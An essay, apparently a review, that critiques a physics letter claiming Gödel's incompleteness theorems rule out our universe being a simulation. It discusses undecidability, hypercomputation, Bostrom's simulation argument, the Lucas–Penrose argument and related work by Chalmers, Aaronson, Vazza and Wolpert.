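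In *Frustration-freeness is decidable but unprovable*, Shiraishi (November 2026) showed that a question can be decidable even if some of its answers are unprovable. A material is frustration-free if a single state minimises the energy of every interaction at once. Shiraishi asked which materials are frustration-free on square grids of every size. For particles with d basic states, there is some grid size L(d) such that any material that is frustration-free at that size is frustration-free at all sizes. An algorithm can therefore answer the question for every material with that d by testing that one grid. Yet Shiraishi also constructed a material that is frustration-free if ZFC is consistent, although ZFC cannot prove that it is. The two results are compatible because no algorithm can calculate a suitable L(d) for every d.

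This material is another version of the theorem-listing machine. Each basic state of a particle represents a square tile, and mismatched neighbouring tiles raise the energy. Shiraishi used a set of tiles that can cover an infinite plane if and only if a machine searching ZFC for a contradiction never halts. The grid is frustration-free at every size under the same condition. Ordinary linear algebra can determine whether any given finite grid is frustration-free. So even if the core could not prove some physical property, that would not show that no algorithm could determine it, let alone that a computer could not simulate the material.

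These results are not concrete evidence for T, because they are about mathematical models, and the undecidable or unprovable claims concern grids of unlimited size, which no experiment can examine.

Nature may, however, contain something infinite. If it does, the best defense of the letter's argument is that undecidable properties are part of reality, so a full simulation would have to include them. Faizal, Krauss and colleagues (2026) argue along these lines in *Reply to “Discussion on the Faizal-Krauss-Shabir-Marino Argument”*, writing that Gödelian truths are "actualized in nature" in the same way as solutions of Einstein's equations, whether or not anyone discovers them.

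Faizal and colleagues are right that a fact does not depend on anyone proving it, but the same applies to facts about a simulated world. If a real infinite material can be gapless without a proof, so can a simulated one. A finite computer could not hold the whole material, but it could not hold an endless row of zeros either, and nobody thinks such a row is non-algorithmic. Their reply does not discuss the difference between running a world and proving facts about it. They end it by citing the spectral gap, among other results, as a sign that incompleteness is part of the structure of the physical universe.

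### What a world beyond algorithms would need

Inferring from incompleteness that the universe cannot be simulated would be valid if nature performed hypercomputation, meaning that some physical process yielded results that no Turing machine could compute. Redden says the authors would have to show that nature does this.

Suppose we number all possible computer programs and add a special cell to the Game of Life that is on at step n if program n eventually halts, and off if it does not. Every step has a definite outcome, but no algorithm can produce the game's whole history, because such an algorithm would solve the halting problem. In this game an undecidable problem affects what happens next, whereas in the ordinary game it only concerns what eventually happens.

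In the letter, Faizal and colleagues come closest to proposing such a process when they discuss collapse, in which a quantum system with several possible outcomes takes on just one of them. Some physicists think that gravity triggers collapse, and Faizal and colleagues interpret gravity-triggered collapse as the meta-theory acting on quantum states. They argue that because quantum logic is undecidable, collapse must lie outside the algorithmic part of physics. But they are again treating a limit on which questions an algorithm can decide as a limit on what it can run. They give no equation in which the outcome of a collapse depends on whether some program halts.

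Redden goes too far in the other direction when he suggests that the Church–Turing thesis explains why nobody has shown hypercomputation to be physically possible. The thesis is about algorithms and does not imply that every physical process follows one. Whether nature contains an exception is an empirical question, and so far there is no evidence of one.

Quantum randomness may look like an exception. In standard quantum mechanics, nothing determines whether a radioactive atom will decay in the next minute, so no algorithm can predict it. An endless series of fair random outcomes is also uncomputable in the strict sense, because the probability that any program prints exactly that series is zero.

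However, as the blog post *Undecidability Does Not Kill Simulation* points out, a simulation only needs to generate outcomes with the right probabilities, not the particular outcomes that occurred in our universe. A computer can calculate those probabilities from quantum theory and then select outcomes using a source of random numbers. Without such a source, it could keep track of the whole quantum state, including every possible outcome. A program can also reproduce the correlations between entangled particles, which rule out certain local explanations, because it can update two distant particles together.

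Randomness does not help a machine solve undecidable problems either. Suppose a machine that tosses coins could determine whether any given program halts, with a probability above one half of being correct. An ordinary machine could then work through longer and longer sequences of possible tosses until one answer had accumulated more than half of the total probability. It would solve the halting problem without coins, which is impossible.

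Even if nature did perform hypercomputation, physicists would find it hard to establish this by observation. Suppose they found a device that seemed to solve the halting problem. They could in principle check an answer of "halts" by running the program, but they could confirm an answer of "never halts" only if somebody found a proof.

However many answers physicists collected from the device, an ordinary program could have produced the same list. Such a program can give the right answers for a million programs if it is told only how many of them halt. It runs them all side by side until that many have stopped, and the rest never will. So the list alone could not show that the device was doing something non-algorithmic. Physicists would also need a well-tested theory of how the device worked, one which implied that its answers remained correct beyond any list they could check.

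## Human minds and Bostrom's simulation argument

In their letter on simulation, Faizal and colleagues reject proposals by the philosophers Nick Bostrom and David Chalmers and the physicist David Deutsch. They write that all three proposals assume that every physical truth is the output of a finite algorithm. Bostrom's proposal, the best known, depends more on a count of people than on any theory of physics.

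### Counting simulated people

Bostrom published his argument in 2003 under the title "Are You Living in a Computer Simulation?". It concerns civilisations that survive long enough to build computers vastly more powerful than ours, a stage he calls "posthuman". Such a civilisation could run ancestor simulations, which are simulations of people like its own forebears, detailed enough for those people to be conscious. Bostrom concludes that at least one of these claims is true:

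1. Almost all civilisations at our level die out before they become posthuman.
2. Almost no posthuman civilisation runs a significant number of ancestor simulations.
3. We are almost certainly living in a simulation.

To see why, let x be the average number of ancestor simulations per civilisation, counting the civilisations that never run any. It equals the share of civilisations that reach the necessary technology, times the share of those that run ancestor simulations, times the average number each of them runs. If a simulation contains about as many people as lived in a real civilisation before its posthuman stage, there are x simulated people for every real one. The simulated fraction of all these people is therefore

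f = x/(x + 1).

Suppose one civilisation in a hundred acquires the technology for ancestor simulations, one in ten of those runs them, and each that does runs 10,000. Then x = 0.01 × 0.1 × 10,000 = 10, and f = 10/11, or about 0.91. With 10,000 simulations each, x is below 1 only if fewer than one civilisation in 10,000 both acquires the technology and runs the simulations.

Bostrom thought the number of simulations could be far higher. He estimated that simulating all the mental activity in human history would take at most 10³⁶ operations, and that a computer with the mass of a planet might perform 10⁴² operations per second. At that speed, it could run a million ancestor simulations every second. So unless one of the two shares is close to zero, f is close to 1. Bostrom holds that if nearly everyone with experiences like ours lives in a simulation, and nothing in those experiences reveals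 who does, we should think we probably do too.

In the *Online Appendices for Reality+*, his book on virtual worlds, Chalmers broadly agrees but disputes some details. For example, many simulations might cover only part of a civilisation's history. If the average simulation held 1% of the people, x in the example above would fall from 10 to 0.1 and f to about 0.09. Running a million simulations per civilisation instead of 10,000 would bring f back to 0.91. He takes more seriously the possibility that unsimulated robots or posthumans with experiences like ours will outnumber the simulated people.

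Bostrom assumes substrate independence, meaning that a suitable computation would be conscious whether it ran on brain cells, silicon chips or anything else. Chalmers considers this far from obvious, so he adds "Conscious sims are impossible" to the list of reasons why we might not be in a simulation.

### A convincing world need not be a complete one

Bostrom's simulations need conscious people and surroundings that look real to them. In *The Simulation Argument FAQ*, Bostrom (2025) grants that simulating an entire universe may well be infeasible but points out that his argument does not require it. The simulators could leave out objects that are very small or very far away and fill in the details when somebody looked or did an experiment. If somebody noticed a discrepancy, they could edit that person's memory or rerun the simulation from an earlier point.

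A simulation like this omits nearly all physical truths, most of them computable, such as the positions of the atoms in the Earth's core. It would be just as convincing if it also omitted truths that no algorithm can derive. Faizal and his co-authors expect to find those mainly at the Planck scale, which no experiment has come close to reaching. So they are wrong about what Bostrom assumes.

They are more accurate about Chalmers. In *The Matrix as Metaphysics*, Chalmers (2003) considers a "Computational Hypothesis", on which computation underlies all microphysical processes. He finds it coherent but does not claim to know that it is true. If some microphysical process were non-computable, this hypothesis would be false, and no ordinary computer could run a simulation that tracks every particle. But the same essay describes a "Macroscopic Matrix" that has tables and books but no microphysics,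 with special provisions for microphysical measurements. Non-computable physics would not rule this out. In *Taking the simulation hypothesis seriously*, Chalmers (2024) wrote that his arguments do not depend on perfect simulations, since the simulated people must be humanlike but need not be exact copies of anyone.

An ancestor simulation of the year 2025 would presumably contain a copy of the letter by Faizal and colleagues. Simulated readers could follow its argument, conclude that they were not in a simulation, and be wrong. Their error would be in accepting the first premise, because their world would contain only the appearance of quantum gravity, not a theory from which everything else followed. We can rely on that premise only if we already know that our world is not like theirs.

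Bostrom's argument also uses evidence about the physics we observe, but he has an answer to this problem. If we are in a simulation, his third claim is true. If we are not, our evidence about what computers can do is sound, and his argument holds. Faizal and colleagues cannot give this answer, because their conclusion is false if we are in a simulation.

Even if we could be sure that we are not simulated, Bostrom's three-way claim would still stand. He says himself that one can accept the simulation argument and reject the simulation hypothesis. Anyone who did both would have to conclude that civilisations like ours almost never become posthuman, or almost never run ancestor simulations when they do. Gödel's theorem would be a strange basis for either conclusion, since both are about what happens to civilisations and what they choose to do.

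The argument from incompleteness could still undermine Bostrom's premises if human minds do something that no algorithm can do. In that case, no ordinary computer could produce people like us, even if it could simulate their surroundings convincingly. Bostrom's three-way claim would still hold, but only because ancestor simulations would be impossible and so nobody would run them.

There are other reasons to doubt that simulated people would be conscious. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith suspects that consciousness depends on electrical oscillations in living neurons. A computer simulating a brain would represent these oscillations but not have them. Chalmers replies that the parts of a computer also affect one another, in patterns that can match those among neurons, though he accepts that biological views may be right. Godfrey-Smith does not deny that a computer could simulate the oscillations,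 so his doubt does not depend on Gödel's theorems.

### The Lucas–Penrose argument

The letter bases its claim that minds exceed algorithms on an argument that the philosopher John Lucas published in 1961 and the mathematical physicist Roger Penrose developed in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). If a mathematician's reasoning about numbers is algorithmic, then some formal system F proves exactly the arithmetic sentences that she could ever establish. F has a Gödel sentence G, which it cannot prove if it is consistent. But the mathematician can follow Gödel's reasoning and see that G is true. She has established something that F cannot prove, so neither F nor any other formal system captures her reasoning.

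However, Gödel's reasoning shows only that G is true if F is consistent, and F can prove that much itself. To conclude that G is true, the mathematician has to know that F is consistent. Since F is supposed to capture her own reasoning, she has to know that her reasoning will never lead to a contradiction. Good mathematicians have been wrong about this. Gottlob Frege spent years deriving arithmetic from what he took to be laws of logic, until Bertrand Russell wrote to him in 1902 to point out that they led to a contradiction. Even if her reasoning is consistent, F might be so long and complicated that she would not recognise it as a description of how she reasons.

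Penrose answered that mathematicians can find and correct their errors, so what counts is what they could establish in principle. He also offered a version of the argument that does not require him to know which system captures his reasoning, and he restated it in a 1995 reply to his critics. He supposes that he is F, a system that captures his reasoning. Because he trusts his own reasoning, he would have to trust F, and also F′, which is F together with the statement that he is F. He would then see that the Gödel sentence of F′ is true. F′ cannot prove that sentence, yet he reached it by reasoning from the assumption that he is F, which F′ should capture, so he concludes that he is not F.

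This still assumes that Penrose knows his own reasoning is sound. Chalmers argued in 1995 that this assumption leads to a contradiction by itself. Consider the sentence "Penrose will never establish this sentence", and suppose Penrose knows that everything he establishes is true. If he established the sentence, it would be false, so he never will. But Penrose can follow this reasoning too, and by doing so he establishes the sentence. He therefore cannot know that everything he establishes is true, whether or not his mind is algorithmic.

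Gödel himself drew a more cautious conclusion in a 1951 lecture. He argued that either the human mind surpasses every machine or there are problems about whole numbers that no human mind could ever solve. He hoped the first was true but did not claim that his theorems proved it.

Even a sound version of the argument would apply only to an idealised mathematician with unlimited time. A real mathematician settles only finitely many questions in a lifetime, so an ordinary program could give the same answers, just as one could match the device that seemed to solve the halting problem.

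Penrose and the anaesthesiologist Stuart Hameroff have proposed a physical mechanism for non-algorithmic thought, in which quantum states collapse inside microtubules, the tiny protein tubes in neurons. Faizal and colleagues adopt this proposal. As they describe it, the truth predicate of quantum gravity produces the collapse, and human brains exploit it to grasp truths that computers cannot. This would connect the Planck scale to human minds, and so to Bostrom's argument, but there is little reason to believe it. Chalmers notes that because of biological noise, any neuron could easily have fired a femtosecond later than it did. A femtosecond is more than 10²⁸ times longer than the Planck time, which is the time light takes to travel one Planck length. Something would have to amplify non-computable details at that scale enormously before they could affect a thought.

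Aaronson, who was on the same conference programme as Hameroff in 2024, wrote afterwards that he did not believe the proposal. Penrose also holds the more general view that the universe is partly uncomputable. Copeland, Shagrir and Sprevak classify this view as an open empirical hypothesis in their survey of theses about computation and physics.

### From mind to world

The journal that published the letter later printed a friendly comment on it. In *Discussion on the Faizal–Krauss–Shabir–Marino Argument about the Theory of Everything*, Khan (2026) calls the paper "brave and highly original" and raises no objection to its logic. Aatif Kaisar Khan, a physicist at the University of Florida, had previously written at least two papers with Faizal and Shabir, *Consequences of Gödel Theorems on Third Quantized Theories* and the one that applies Chaitin's theorem to quantum gravity.

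Khan worried that the references to Lucas and Penrose could mislead readers into thinking that the universe depends on human insight. He asked the authors to state that non-algorithmic understanding belongs to nature itself. He also suggested that this understanding is "consciousness-like" and exists in a Platonic realm, and that human consciousness is a local, limited manifestation of it.

In their reply, Faizal and colleagues largely agree. They describe their argument as a generalisation of the Lucas–Penrose idea "from mind to world". They now write that the truth predicate is definitely not human consciousness, and resembles it only in that it "actualizes" truths no algorithm can generate. In their account, the truth predicate comes before information, which comes before physical things, which come before brains. They take no position on whether human insight depends on quantum effects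 in the brain, and say their argument does not need the microtubule proposal.

This lets them avoid the objection about consistency. In their account of the debate about minds, human mathematical thought is either inconsistent or partly non-algorithmic. They leave that choice open, but argue that reality cannot be inconsistent and so must contain something non-algorithmic. Critics of Lucas and Penrose usually have a third possibility in mind, that human reasoning is both consistent and algorithmic, although we cannot prove that it is consistent. The world could likewise be both consistent and algorithmic, as the Game of Life is.

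The new version is also weaker because Faizal and colleagues do not identify anything the world does that an algorithm could not. Lucas and Penrose at least described the mind's ability to recognise that G is true, which machines supposedly lack. Pointing to the truth of G is not enough, since G would be just as true in a world that ran on an algorithm.

Faizal and colleagues give up their only relevant connection to Bostrom's argument when they move from claims about the mind to claims about the world. If they take no position on whether human thought is algorithmic, they have no grounds for denying that a computer could produce it. On their picture, brains come at the end of a chain that begins with the truth predicate, but this doesn't show that brains are non-algorithmic, because pocket calculators come at the end of such a chain too and are algorithmic.

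### Simulators with non-algorithmic physics

Even if physics and human minds are non-algorithmic, the simulators might live in a universe with the same kind of physics and build machines that use it. Aaronson raised this possibility in a February 2024 blog post, *On whether we're living in a simulation*, more than a year before the letter. He suggested that the halting problem would be no obstacle to God, and wrote that discovering that Penrose and Hameroff were right would tell us something profound about any mechanism that could simulate our world, but not whether we live in a simulation.

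Computer scientists have a precise model of such a machine. In 1939 Turing described a computer that can consult an "oracle", a component that correctly answers questions no algorithm can. With an oracle for the halting problem, it could run the modified Game of Life that no algorithm can run, by consulting the oracle at each step. These machines have a halting problem of their own, which their oracle cannot solve, so there would be some worlds they could not simulate either. But for every oracle there is a more powerful one, and nobody knows which of them, if any, the simulators' physics would allow.

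Faizal and his co-authors have two answers. One is that a simulation is algorithmic by nature. That is true if "simulation" means something that runs on an ordinary computer, but then the claim depends entirely on that definition. If beings in another universe created us on a machine with an oracle, we would still be in the situation that the simulation hypothesis describes, whatever we called the machine. They would also need to explain why, if the truth predicate is part of nature, no machine could use it. On the view they took from Penrose and Hameroff, brains use it, and brains are physical objects.

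In their paper on Chaitin's theorem, Faizal and colleagues give another answer, that the same argument applies to the civilisation running the simulation. Its universe might be a simulation too, but the sequence has to end with a universe that is not. Bostrom would agree, since his argument is about our universe, not the unsimulated one. If Faizal and colleagues' argument did hold for the unsimulated universe, it would show that the physics there is non-algorithmic, which is what its inhabitants would need to simulate ours.

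In 2025 the astrophysicist Franco Vazza estimated the energy needed to simulate the visible universe, the Earth alone, and a coarser Earth that would still agree with observations of high-energy neutrinos. He found that if the simulators' universe has the same physics as ours, the energy requirements are impossible to meet or absurdly large in every case. Bostrom replies that Vazza misses the point by demanding a fully comprehensive simulation. This is a little unfair, since Vazza also considered the coarser Earth, but even that version computes a whole planet, whereas Bostrom's simulators could fake the neutrino readings. Vazza accepts that a universe with very different physics could simulate ours. His conclusion is therefore much more limited than the letter's, and other physicists can check his numbers.

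David Wolpert, a physicist and computer scientist, uses the theory of computation to reach nearly the opposite conclusion from Faizal and colleagues. In *Implications of computer science theory for the simulation hypothesis* (2024), he assumes that a Turing machine can compute every physical process, which they deny. He then applies a theorem by Stephen Kleene, which implies that a program can obtain its own complete text and compute with it. Wolpert uses this to prove that a universe could contain a computer that simulates that same universe, including the computer itself. It is therefore mathematically possible that we live in a simulation we are running ourselves. Kleene's theorem relies on the same kind of self-reference that Gödel used to construct G.
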